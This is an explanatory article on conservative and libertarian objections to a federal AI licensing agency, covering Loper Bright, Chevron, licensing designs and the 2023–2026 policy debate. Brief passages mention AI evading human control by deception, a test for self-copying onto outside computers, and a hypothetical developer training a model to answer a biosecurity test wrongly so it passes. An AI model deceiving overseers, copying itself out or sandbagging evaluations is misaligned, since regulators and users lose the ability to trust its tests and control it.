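# Objections to a federal AI licensing agency from administrative law and limited-government thought after Loper Bright

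## What an AI licensing agency would do and where its power would come from

A federal AI licensing agency is a proposed U.S. government body that companies would need permission from before training, holding or releasing a highly capable AI model. This approach is also called approval regulation. Supporters compare it with how the government already approves drugs, aircraft and nuclear reactors. Many conservatives and libertarians object to the discretion, or range of choices, that a licensing statute would leave to officials. Their objection is part of an older dispute over the administrative state, the federal agencies that make rules, decide cases and enforce law under powers that Congress gives them.

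No federal AI licensing agency exists as of December 2026, though several bills would create one. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference, the rule that judges accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Under the major questions doctrine, the Court also requires clear authorization from Congress when an agency claims power of vast economic or political significance.

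### Frontier models and the points where a license could apply

The proposals concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) is a white paper by 24 authors from universities, think tanks, AI companies and elsewhere. It defines frontier models as foundation models (models that learn from broad data and adapt to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Its examples include helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control by deception. The definition includes the word "could" because many precautions have to start before anyone knows what a model can do. It excludes a specialized program for designing toxic molecules, however dangerous, because Anderljung and colleagues thought narrower laws suited such a program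 better.

A regulator cannot apply such a definition to a model that does not exist yet. The white paper suggested looking at training computation as a starting point, and bills often set a compute threshold, a number of training operations (such as 10^26) above which the law covers a model. The number is fairly easy to check but only loosely related to danger. Better data or algorithms can produce an equally capable model with less computation, as Anderljung and colleagues pointed out, and they conceded that their own definition was too imprecise for regulatory use. Someone therefore has to decide which models the law covers and keep revising that decision, and much of the legal dispute is about whether Congress or an agency should do so.

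A license could attach to any of four things:

- Hardware. A company would need a permit to buy or operate more than a certain quantity of specialized chips. Export controls already work this way for many sales of advanced chips abroad.
- Training. The company would need permission before a large training run and might have to show that it can protect the finished model from theft. Experimental aircraft offer a rough parallel, since they need a special certificate before anyone may test them.
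- Possession of the model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Whoever copies them has the model. The parallel here is the Federal Select Agent Program, under which most people who possess, use or transfer certain dangerous pathogens and toxins must register with the government and submit to inspections.
- Release. This can mean publishing the weights or selling access through an interface while the weights stay on the company's computers. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, a legal analysis by two authors from AI safety organizations, treat these as separate gates. Drug approval is the usual comparison.

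An agency could also require approval at more than one stage. Mark and Scher note that the Federal Aviation Administration certifies an aircraft's design and then, separately, its manufacture, and that the builder of a nuclear reactor needs a permit to construct it and a separate license to run it.

The most familiar approach is to require a license before a model's release, but Anderljung and colleagues doubted that this would be enough. Thieves can steal a model before its release, and a company can put a model to powerful use internally without ever selling it. Anderljung and colleagues also cited Meta's language model LLaMa. In February 2023 Meta offered the model's weights only to researchers who applied, and within a week users had posted the weights on several websites.

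Licensing differs from most other regulation because a company may not act until an official agrees. Under an ordinary safety rule, the company can act first, and officials may punish it afterwards if it broke the rule. A slow or undecided licensing official therefore has the same effect, for a while, as one who refuses, which partly explains why critics of agency discretion single out licensing.

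The white paper supported licensing only conditionally. It said that requiring licenses for the models of 2023 might burden developers out of proportion to the risk, and it favored reserving licenses for activities that could cause large-scale harm and where other rules looked inadequate. It also warned that a regulator without enough expertise could fall under the influence of the companies it oversees.

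### The licensing proposal since 2023

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed an AI licensing agency to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on May 16, 2023. When Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what rules they would make, Altman first suggested "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the license, according to the transcript, *Senate Hearing 118-037*. He also wanted safety tests, such as whether a model can copy itself onto outside computers, and independent auditors to check the results. He told another senator that he had in mind future systems approaching artificial general intelligence, and that the models of the day did not need a licensing agency.

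Of the other witnesses, Gary Marcus, a professor and AI researcher, preferred something like the Food and Drug Administration, where the developer would argue that a model's benefits outweigh its harms and qualified outsiders would review the argument. Christina Montgomery of IBM did not think a new agency was needed. She wanted rules for particular uses of AI, which existing regulators could enforce. When Senator Lindsey Graham pressed her, she conceded that some tools might need a license. Graham compared AI to nuclear power plants, which nobody may build without a license, and asked for an agency "more nimble and smarter than Congress".

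The subcommittee's chair and ranking member, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, announced a framework for legislation on September 8, 2023. Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) reported that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of that year. The outline from Senator Blumenthal's office calls for an independent oversight body to register companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. To hold a license, a developer would have to maintain programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. Officials can check whether a company has a testing program without deciding whether its model is safe enough for the public, which is the test Marcus had in mind. Deciding whether a model is safe enough gives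 officials far more discretion.

Later bills put the regulator in the Commerce Department. Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues from both parties introduced one of them, *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office* (U.S. Senate, 2024), in December 2024. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious frontier AI bills in Congress. One of these, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

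An executive order of June 2, 2026, quoted by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The center argues that the administration's later actions amount to such a requirement anyway. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) also calls the White House's unpublished framework a de facto licensing system. An agency of the kind Altman described would need a licensing statute, and neither the order nor the framework is one.

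### How a federal agency gets its power and uses it

An agency has only the powers that Congress delegates to it, so an act of Congress must authorize it to make rules or decisions with legal force. Mark and Scher therefore conclude that approval regulation for AI would require new legislation.

Congress delegates partly because it cannot keep up. Senators Graham and Elizabeth Warren, proposing a commission for digital platforms in 2023, wrote that Congress was too slow and lacked the technical expertise. Congress also delegates because lawmakers who disagree can all support a vague phrase, which leaves the agency to work out what it requires. Justice Antonin Scalia described the Telecommunications Act of 1996 as a model of ambiguity. Brookings' *The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine and AI regulation* (2023), by two former Federal Communications Commission officials recalling the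 negotiations, says the ambiguous passages were essential to getting the votes.

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 governs how most agencies take two main kinds of action, rulemaking and adjudication. A rule applies to everyone in a class. Agencies ordinarily make rules through notice and comment, in which they publish a draft, take public comments, and answer the important ones when they issue the final text. An adjudication settles a particular case, such as whether to grant or deny a license, and the procedure can be quite informal unless another statute requires a hearing. The agency must still act within a reasonable time and briefly state its grounds when it denies an application. Before it withdraws a license, it must normally warn the holder in writing and allow a chance to comply. It may skip the warning if the violation was willful or if public safety requires it, and an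 AI regulator would probably want to use that exception.

A person injured by the agency's final decision can usually sue. Section 706 of the Administrative Procedure Act directs the reviewing court to "decide all relevant questions of law" and to set aside agency action that is unlawful on any of several grounds. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024), judges determine what the statute means and, where it gives the agency a choice, check that the agency stayed within the limits of that choice and reasoned its way to a decision.

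### One permit application, from statute to lawsuit

To see where each legal question comes up, suppose Congress passes a short statute creating an Office of Frontier AI. Nobody may release a frontier model without a permit from the Office, which must refuse one if the model would pose an unreasonable risk to public safety. The statute defines a frontier model only as a general-purpose model of the highest capability, and it authorizes the Office to make whatever rules are necessary to carry out the act.

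The question of whether Congress could grant this power arises as soon as the statute takes effect. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not give away legislative power and must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. Opponents of the Office will say that "unreasonable risk" is not such a principle. They may also invoke the First Amendment, which Mark and Scher think likely protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. A court will normally not hear such arguments until the statute harms, or plainly threatens, someone in particular.

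The Office now makes a rule by notice and comment. The rule defines a frontier model as any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, or any smaller model that does equally well on the Office's tests. It also requires a permit before training begins, because a model may leak before its release.

The statute's phrase "of the highest capability" may or may not cover a small model with high scores. Before *Loper Bright*, a court that found the phrase ambiguous would have accepted any reasonable reading by the Office. Now the court decides on the best reading itself, though it may give the Office's view some weight. The rule also covers training, but the statute mentions only release, so Congress may not have granted that power at all. Requiring a permit for training would let the Office stop some of the country's largest companies from developing new models, and a judge may well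 refuse to find so much power in a general authority to make necessary rules.

A company then applies to release a model whose training took 7 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold, but whose scores match those of the leading systems. The company submits an outside auditor's report, which found that the model gives a novice little help with biological weapons beyond what is already available elsewhere. The Office's own testers train a copy of the model further and get much more help from it. The Office denies the permit in a three-page letter that describes its own test and omits the auditor's.

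At this stage, a court using arbitrary-and-capricious review checks that the agency considered the relevant evidence and explained its decision rationally. The judge will not rerun the tests or decide how dangerous the model is. The Office's decision is vulnerable because the Office ignored the auditor, and it would be vulnerable even if the Office's own test were better.

The company sues over both the denial and the rule, and it can make all of these arguments in one case. What it wins depends on which of them succeeds:

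- If the letter was badly reasoned, the court will ordinarily send the application back, and the Office may deny it again with a better explanation.
- If the statute does not cover the smaller model, the company needs no permit for it.
- If Congress never authorized permits for training, the Office loses that part of its rule and has to ask Congress for the power.
- If the statute itself violates the Constitution, Congress has to change what it gives the Office, because plainer words for the same power would not help.

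Judges generally prefer to decide a case without ruling on the constitutional question. While the case is pending, the model usually stays unreleased because the applicant needs a permit to release it.

### Policy objections, statutory claims and constitutional claims

Arguments about an AI agency often run together three claims that need different evidence and go to different audiences. The first is that officials should not have so much discretion over AI. This is a policy objection for Congress and the voters to weigh, since a statute can be both unwise and lawful. The second is that the agency exceeded its statute. A lawyer who makes this claim accepts the statute as valid and argues about what Congress enacted, and a judge can agree while thinking the agency's rule is good policy. The third is that the statute is unconstitutional, so the agency may not use the power even if it followed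 its instructions exactly. Section 706 of the Administrative Procedure Act has separate paragraphs for agency action beyond statutory authority and action contrary to constitutional right, but none for a delegation that was merely unwise.

The companies that brought *Loper Bright* also challenged Chevron deference on constitutional grounds, but the Court based its decision on the Administrative Procedure Act alone. Because Congress can amend that act, the Congressional Research Service lists a law restoring Chevron among Congress's options. Such a law would revive the constitutional arguments that the Court left undecided.

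A person's views on policy and law also need not match. The Brookings commentary, written by former officials, favored an expert agency for digital technology but said nobody could tell whether its important decisions would survive a major questions challenge. An opponent of licensing can consistently believe that Congress has the power to create such an agency but would be foolish to do so.

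## The conservative and libertarian case against giving experts broad discretion over AI

Conservative and libertarian critics of AI licensing mostly accept that AI can cause harm, but they object to letting officials decide in advance, under a loose standard, which models may exist. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute and Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, made an early version of this case in *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* (2023), written after Sam Altman's Senate testimony. They thought the government could already deal with AI without another regulator. Reason, a libertarian magazine, quotes Thierer as saying that America went through the digital revolution without a "Federal Internet Agency". At a 2024 House hearing on "White House Overreach on AI", Thierer urged Congress to build on its earlier internet policy, under which companies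 generally launched products without permission and answered for harm afterwards.

The critics differ over what should replace licensing. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay in Chilson's newsletter, recommends voluntary testing, common standards and quick responses to specific threats. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that private bodies, authorized and overseen by the government, certify developers that volunteer. Certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. Ball does not think punishing misuse is enough. If criminals used one model to commit 10,000 frauds in a day, the police would have to pursue every case, while the developer would have little duty to prevent the next one. Ball later became the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan,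 and he said on The Cognitive Revolution podcast (*Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*) that he was going to build a policy team at OpenAI.

The case against broad discretion combines five arguments. They have different premises, and a reader can accept some of them without the others.

### Accountability: nobody elected the officials who would decide

Daren Bakst argues in *Congress, Not Agencies, Should Answer Major Policy Questions* (2024), a paper for the libertarian think tank the Competitive Enterprise Institute, that laws with large effects should come from people whom voters can remove. Agency officials do not face elections, and an AI licensing office would decide who may build a technology that affects most of the economy. Bakst was writing about agencies in general, but in a footnote he listed a model AI bill from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, among proposals he thought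 would weaken the major questions doctrine.

Bakst argues that Congress is more likely than an agency to consider costs and tradeoffs, because a bill's sponsors have to persuade members who represent different kinds of voters. He adds that laws tend to last, whereas an agency may reverse its policy when a new administration arrives. Some people object that Congress is too broken to act, but Bakst calls gridlock "a feature, not a bug" because the Constitution was designed to make sweeping laws hard to pass.

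*What Overruling Chevron Means for AI* (Ball, 2024) describes how far an agency can move from its origins. After the Civil War, Congress created a fisheries office with one employee and a budget of $5,000. Its successor has 4,200 employees and a budget of just over $1 billion. In 2013, although Congress had not changed the law, that agency decided to make more fishermen pay for the government observers on their boats, and the fishermen's lawsuit became *Loper Bright*.

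Another reason Ball wants Congress to decide is that he expects AI to threaten the income of lawyers, teachers, doctors and media companies while benefiting their customers. Technical expertise cannot determine how much one group should lose for another's gain. He regards this as a political choice and worries that legislators would use an expert agency to avoid making it.

Supporters of licensing reply that Congress would make the basic decision by passing the statute. Under the Center for AI Policy's model bill, the president would also appoint the head of the agency, subject to Senate confirmation. Supporters doubt that Congress could do the detailed work itself. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, points out in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that Congress can take several years to act, and that AI could go from an amusing toy to the equivalent of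 a country of geniuses in that time. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *RTFB* (2024), a commentary on the model bill, wrote that anyone who expects Congress to settle the details as threats develop either does not believe in the threats or does not know how Congress works.

Supporters can also point to public opinion, though the evidence is thin. AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA* reproduces a passage from Anderljung and colleagues that cites a January 2022 poll in which 52 percent favored having a regulator approve certain AI systems in advance. The poll predates ChatGPT, and people who favor an agency may still dislike its decisions.

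Bakst mainly objects to an agency claiming a power Congress never gave it, and he would require a clear statement from Congress granting that power. Most of his objection would lapse if Congress explicitly voted for a licensing agency. But congressional gridlock, which leaves companies free to release models while there is no licensing statute, would then keep the agency's rules in force even if most voters came to dislike them.

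### Knowledge: no central body can foresee the uses and risks

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that the knowledge needed for economic decisions is scattered among many people, and that no central authority can collect it. Critics of licensing apply this argument to AI because users discover many of a model's uses after its release. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* contrasts a pill, which a company designs and tests for a specific use, with a model that may help one person read a medical scan and another detect fraud.

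AI risks are hard to foresee. In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, gives the example of hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. Developers cannot predict or eliminate these errors even with full access to their own models. AEI therefore doubts that officials could certify a model as safe and warns that a certificate would give people false confidence.

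Ball also raises practical objections. Many compute thresholds failed to cover the first reasoning models because legislators had chosen the thresholds before such models existed. Reasoning models get much of their ability from extra training after the main run. Companies also change their models almost every week, so an official who approves a model may soon be responsible for a different one. Government agencies are usually slow to adopt new technology, and Congress often underfunds them. He cites the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips. Both parties support its work, but it runs on outdated computer systems. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, Ball said his big concern was that early decisions would lock society into a bad arrangement.

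Amodei accepts much of this. He writes that regulators often lack the information to make complicated economic tradeoffs. He says Anthropic at first supported only disclosure laws because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form AI's dangers would take. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for mandatory tests in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. An official who tests whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen does not need to predict how hospitals will use that model.

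The government also has some knowledge that companies lack. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the center-left think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues that intelligence agencies should take part in model reviews because they hold relevant classified information. He agrees with critics that the government is not ready. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that evaluates models, has a budget of $15 million, and he thinks it needs at least $100 million a year.

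AEI's example shows that a test cannot guarantee safety, though AEI concedes that certification can reduce some risks. Developers' limited understanding of their own models is also a poor reason to leave the decision entirely to them. The knowledge argument is much stronger against a standard such as "unreasonable risk", or against Marcus's proposal that a developer show that benefits outweigh harms, because an official would have to estimate the value of uses that nobody has found yet. A test limited to a few dangers avoids that estimate, but it may therefore block a model whose benefits would have far outweighed the danger.

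### Incentives: officials get the blame for harm and not for delay

Families know whom to blame when a regulator approves a drug that kills people, but most never find out when a delayed drug would have saved someone. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* calls the people who die waiting an "invisible graveyard" and argues that officials are too cautious because these deaths go unnoticed. The Food and Drug Administration first approved the beta blocker propranolol, a heart drug, in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe. It did not approve the drug for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The essay cites estimates that delays in approving beta blockers caused thousands of deaths a year.

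Delay may matter even more for AI because models go out of date quickly. The essay notes that a typical drug takes 10 to 15 years to get from discovery to registration, while AI models often come and go in 10 to 15 months. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) puts the Federal Aviation Administration's safety reviews of new aircraft at five to nine years. Ball, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (Willison 2026), explains that developers have only a few months after a release before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. A six-month review would use up half the life of a model that rivals overtake within a year.

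Supporters of strict licensing agree that officials would fear a bad approval more than a bad refusal, and some favor this. Mowshowitz wrote that the top priority should be never to approve a dangerous model by mistake. He criticized the model bill for giving rejected companies several chances to appeal, because courts use such protections to avoid punishing the innocent. This caution makes more sense for AI than for most drugs, which mainly endanger the patients who take them. A model that helps someone start an epidemic endangers people who never used it, and a company cannot recall model weights it has published.

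Other supporters would try to reduce the harm from delay. Sexton wants any decision to block a model to have a time limit and to be reversible where possible, and he would give defenders of critical infrastructure access before the general public. Amodei distinguishes AI models from the products people make with them. He thinks the Food and Drug Administration is too slow for the medicines that AI will help discover, and he wants it to accept some computer simulations in place of experiments.

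The history of drug approval is good evidence that regulators' caution can cause deaths, but an AI official would work under different pressures. Patients who would have benefited from an unapproved drug usually do not know it, whereas a large AI company knows which model the government is holding up and has the money to complain. The official would therefore hear from the company, but probably not from the many users who would have gained from the model.

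Delaying a model's release could also make the public less safe. A release permit does not restrict a company's internal use of the model. Helen Toner of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, quoted by the AI policy group Encode, adds that barriers to release would lengthen the period in which outside experts cannot examine the model. Supporters of licensing could respond by proposing permits for training or internal use as well, but that would give officials even more power.

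### Capture: large developers could shape the rules

Public choice economics studies officials, politicians and lobbyists as people with their own interests. One of its main findings is that companies often come to influence the agencies that regulate them. Ball stresses that this does not require corruption. The companies understand the technology better than the officials, the two groups meet constantly, and the officials get used to relying on the companies' judgment.

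Critics saw signs of this in 2023, when Thierer and Chilson described how friendly the senators were to Altman and how pleased Senator Dick Durbin was that AI companies were asking for regulation. AEI argues that OpenAI and Anthropic can absorb the cost of approval much more easily than a startup, so economists were less surprised than most people when Altman asked for a licensing agency. The same suspicion applies to Amodei's proposal, which Anthropic intends to support financially. But a company can profit from a justified rule, so its motives don't show whether the danger is real.

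Ball thinks technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. He worries more that a central AI regulator would be a "chokepoint" where any profession that feared competition from AI could seek protection. Lawyers, for example, might ask for a rule that a licensed lawyer must review an AI system's legal advice, and the regulator could present the rule as a safety measure.

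The usual reply is to exempt small companies. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, would apply its main disclosure duties only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to the Cato Institute's primer on the draft. A successful startup would still take on the burden just as it became a serious rival to the incumbents, although by then it could probably afford the legal costs.

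Rules against conflicts of interest are another option, but they make it harder to hire people who understand AI. The Center for AI Policy's model bill would bar people from senior posts if they had worked at a frontier AI company in the previous three years. Mowshowitz, who shared the worry about officials moving between the agency and the companies, thought this might be too harsh. An agency that cannot recruit from the leading companies will have fewer ties to them, but it will also know less about their models and depend more on what they tell it.

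Ball would let several private certifiers compete, because he sees no reason to give the government a monopoly on regulation. This design has its own risk of capture. Sexton warns that auditors paid by AI companies could become rubber stamps. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, liked the draft act's use of private auditors but worried that companies could capture the process for licensing them. Ball himself says that capture is a risk of almost any regulation. The risk of capture is therefore a reason to compare designs, but it does not by itself show that having no regulator is best.

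### Political abuse: a permit gives an administration leverage

A company that needs a permit to sell its main product has good reason to please whoever grants it. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that an administration could use this to extract concessions from AI companies. The first concessions might serve the public, but later ones could restrict what models can tell people. In the Cato commentary *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, Londoño (2026) expects an AI regulator to punish companies the administration dislikes. Will Duffield, also of Cato, called the Center for AI Policy's bill an unconstitutional "prior restraint", meaning a requirement to get permission before speaking. The argument about abuse is separate and would matter even if Duffield's constitutional objection failed.

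Both sides now cite the events of June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls against two models that Anthropic had already released, and the company shut off access to both. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic as a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year. Londoño complains that nobody outside the government knew what made the models too dangerous or what would make them safe. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), Ball likewise wrote that the administration itself did not seem to know what its wider testing program required. Sexton asks whether officials would have treated OpenAI the same way after a similar report about its model.

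Sexton says only that the government's action appeared political, and none of this proves that it was. The episode does show that an administration can stop a model without a licensing agency. Sexton therefore wants Congress to require reviews by law, with public standards that apply to every company. He admits that giving the decision to the executive branch has a disadvantage, because a future administration could still abuse the power. Amodei would limit the government to his four risks and add protections against favoritism.

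### Precise rules invite evasion, and judgment invites favoritism

It is difficult to prevent abuse by replacing officials' judgment with exact rules, as Mowshowitz explained. He favors strong regulation of frontier AI, and he thought the Center for AI Policy's model bill was serious and well drafted. But the bill would score each permit application on a list of factors, including the applicant's "resources, abilities, reputation and willingness" to carry out its safety plans. Officials could therefore refuse a company they did not trust even if it met every technical requirement. Mowshowitz thought this could lead the agency to deny Elon Musk a permit or shut out newcomers.

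Suppose Congress instead gives the licensing official no discretion. A developer gets a permit if its model scores below 20 percent on a fixed test of knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon. One developer removes dangerous material from the training data, and its model scores 15 percent. Another gets the same score by training its model to give wrong answers to questions that look like the test. The official has to approve both models, even though the second still contains the knowledge and a determined user can get it out.

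If Congress lowered the passing score to 5 percent, the dishonest developer would train its model a little harder on the test and pass, while the honest developer would fail. Mowshowitz therefore thinks that rules that ignore a company's intentions have to be much stricter for everyone to give the same protection, and he expects that some tricks would still get through.

Congress could also let the official judge whether a test score reflects what the model can really do. The official could then deny a license to a dishonest developer, but could also claim to doubt the score of a company that has criticized the president. Outsiders would have trouble telling whether the doubt was sincere.

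The agency could reduce the problem by publishing the passing score but keeping the questions secret, and by replacing the test for everybody once a year. It would then be using its judgment to set a general rule, where favoring one company is harder than in a single permit decision. Mowshowitz wanted to move partly in this direction, with more hard requirements in the statute and fewer points for general merit, but he still thought the agency needed broad discretion to revise thresholds and to impose temporary barriers quickly. The model bill would also assign each application to three randomly chosen judges, which makes it harder to arrange a friendly or hostile panel, though Mowshowitz worried that the results would be unpredictable.

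Developers can also evade a compute threshold by keeping each model just below it. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that laws should instead cover large AI developers as companies, so that keeping a particular model small would gain them nothing. In his own paper, Ball says such regulation could cover a company's business practices, internal processes and whole approach to safety. Because these are matters of judgment, closing the loophole this way would leave officials more to judge about each company.

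Mowshowitz did not resolve the dilemma. He did not trust the process in the bill but knew of no better alternative to a flexible agency. His position depends on how bad he thinks the worst outcome could be. People can accept some evasion in exchange for equal treatment if they expect dangerous models to cause limited harm, but much less easily if they expect a catastrophe.

### Which objections a precise statute would answer

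Some of the critics' arguments apply to any license, and others mainly to a license with a vague standard. The table divides each argument into the part that would remain under a carefully drafted standard and the part that vagueness adds.

| Argument | Applies to any license | Applies only to a vague license |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Unelected officials decide individual cases | They also decide how much risk the country should accept |
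| Knowledge | Tests miss some dangers and thresholds go out of date | Officials must also guess the value of undiscovered uses |
| Incentives | Officials fear a bad approval more than a bad refusal | They can keep asking for more evidence |
| Capture | Large companies influence the statute and can afford to comply | They can also lobby over what the standard means in each case |
| Political abuse | Officials choose which violations to pursue | They can refuse a disfavored company and give a plausible technical reason |

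A better-written statute would weaken the arguments from knowledge and incentives the least. Congress could counter officials' caution by making approval automatic after a deadline, but people who fear catastrophe more than delay would not want approval granted before the review is finished. The arguments from accountability and political abuse depend much more on how the statute is written. If Congress itself lists the dangers, sets the standard of proof and requires published reasons, officials have fewer political choices to make and find it harder to hide a bad motive.

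In his commentary, Londoño similarly calls approval on the model of the Food and Drug Administration "deeply flawed" but considers the White House's informal control of models even worse, because a formal process has to give public reasons, allow appeals and stay within limits set by Congress. He asks Congress for a statute with clear standards that applies only to significant risks. The Cato Institute's primer likewise welcomed the Great American AI Act as a replacement for unpredictable decisions by regulators. The draft relies on disclosure and audits and requires no permit before release, so libertarians can accept it without accepting licensing.

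### The White House framework of March 2026 and the division on the right

In March 2026 the Trump administration adopted much of the critics' position. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) advised Congress not to create "any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI", and to rely instead on industry-led standards and existing regulators that know their own industries. It also asked Congress to stop the government from pressuring AI companies to change content for partisan reasons, and to keep states from regulating AI development.

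The framework is advice and does not bind Congress. It left some room for federal oversight by recommending that national security agencies have enough technical capacity to understand frontier models and plan for their dangers. Its wording would also allow a new body that tests models without making rules, and it might allow new powers for an existing office. In *A view from DC*, a column for an association of privacy professionals, Zweifel-Keegan noted that the Great American AI Act would expand CAISI without creating a new agency as such.

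The administration's position soon changed. In May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) relayed a *New York Times* report that the White House was considering a formal government role in vetting all new models before release. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said companies might have to prove advanced models safe "just like an FDA drug". Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, then softened the message, promising to empower innovators, "not bureaucracy".

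Free-market groups also disagreed about the framework. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Strikes the Right Balance* praised it but objected to its proposed grants and tax incentives for small businesses. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Trump's AI plan clears the field* was more hostile and argued that the real problem with AI is the government. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance and the Cato Institute both opposed a rival 291-page draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. The draft covered subjects from children's safety to the treatment of conservatives, and Cato called it a "kitchen sink" of regulation.

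Other Republicans want stronger federal control of the models themselves. Senator Hawley proposed a licensing framework with Blumenthal in 2023 and sponsors a bill for mandatory federal testing. *Trump, Anthropic, and What We Should Fear from AI*, an article in the traditionalist-right magazine *Chronicles*, complains that commentators rarely explain why private companies should be allowed to build such powerful AI at all. This puts the burden of justification on the companies' defenders, whereas libertarians usually put it on the government. In June 2026, Zweifel-Keegan thought that populist arguments for AI regulation might not yet have caught on among Republicans, but that national security concerns had made them more open to legislation.

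## What Loper Bright changed and what it left to agencies

An AI licensing statute would soon lead to lawsuits over its meaning. From 1984 to 2024, Chevron deference gave agencies a large advantage in such lawsuits. *Loper Bright* removed that advantage, but agencies can still make the choices that Congress gives them in the statute itself. An AI agency's power would therefore depend heavily on a few phrases in its statute.

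### How Chevron deference worked

The doctrine takes its name from *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), a case about the Clean Air Act. Congress had required permits for building or modifying "stationary sources" of air pollution, without making clear whether a source was a whole plant or each polluting machine inside it. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) let states count a whole plant as one source. A company could then add a dirty machine without a permit if it cut emissions elsewhere in the plant. The Supreme Court upheld the EPA's reading and laid down two steps for later cases:

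1. The judge uses the ordinary methods of reading a statute, such as studying its text and context, to find out whether Congress answered the exact question. If Congress did, that answer decides the case.
2. If the statute is silent or ambiguous on the question, the judge accepts the agency's reading as long as it is reasonable, even if the judge would have read the statute differently.

*What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?* (Bullock 2024), an essay for the Institute for Law & AI, illustrates Chevron's second step with a case about electric motors. Congress had let the Department of Energy set efficiency standards for "small electric motors", and the department applied them to motors of up to three horsepower. Manufacturers argued that a motor of more than one horsepower was not small. The court found the phrase ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable,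 so the department won. Without Chevron, the court would have had to decide for itself what Congress meant by "small".

The Supreme Court later justified the doctrine by presuming that when Congress leaves an ambiguity in a statute an agency administers, it would rather have the agency resolve it than a court. The justices gradually limited this presumption. To get deference, an agency usually had to reach its reading through notice and comment or a formal hearing, and it got no deference on major questions.

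Because judges deferred to the agency's latest reading of a statute, the law could change with each new administration. In the *Relentless v Department of Commerce oral arguments* (2024), held in the companion case to *Loper Bright*, Justice Neil Gorsuch gave the example of broadband. The Court had accepted the Bush administration's reading of communications law. Although Congress never changed the statute, the next administration proposed the opposite rule, the one after that moved back toward the Bush position, and the Biden administration was considering reversing it again.

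### What the Court decided

The fishermen challenged observer fees that the fisheries statute did not expressly require Atlantic herring boats to pay. The statute required three other groups to cover such costs and capped the fees for two of them at 2 or 3 percent of the value of the catch. The National Marine Fisheries Service nevertheless made a rule that could require herring boat owners to pay up to $710 a day, which it estimated could reduce their annual returns by as much as 20 percent. Two appeals courts applied Chevron and upheld the rule.

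In the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for six justices that Chevron deference violates section 706 of the Administrative Procedure Act. That section leaves questions of law to the courts. It requires deferential review of an agency's policy choices and findings of fact, but includes no such requirement for legal questions. Roberts took the omission as a sign that Congress expected judges to answer those questions themselves, as they had since the early republic. Courts must therefore use their independent judgment to decide what a statute means.

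Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting with Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, pointed out that section 706 does not require courts to interpret statutes without deference either. In her view, a judge who decides whether an agency's reading is reasonable is still deciding a question of law. Roberts answered that Congress did not need to spell out what courts had always done.

The majority also rejected Chevron's presumption that when Congress leaves a statute unclear, it means for the agency to resolve it. Congress may not have been able to settle the question, or may never have thought of it, and in neither case has it necessarily chosen the agency to decide. Judges often face unclear statutes in cases that involve no agency, and they resolve them by looking for the best reading. Roberts concluded that there is a best reading in agency cases too, and that "if it is not the best,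 it is not permissible".

He added that a statute keeps the meaning it had when Congress enacted it. This affects AI more than most fields because the technology changes quickly. An old word can cover a new invention, but an agency cannot change the word's meaning to keep up with the technology. Once the Supreme Court has settled what an undefined term in an AI statute means, an agency that wants a different meaning would normally have to ask Congress for it.

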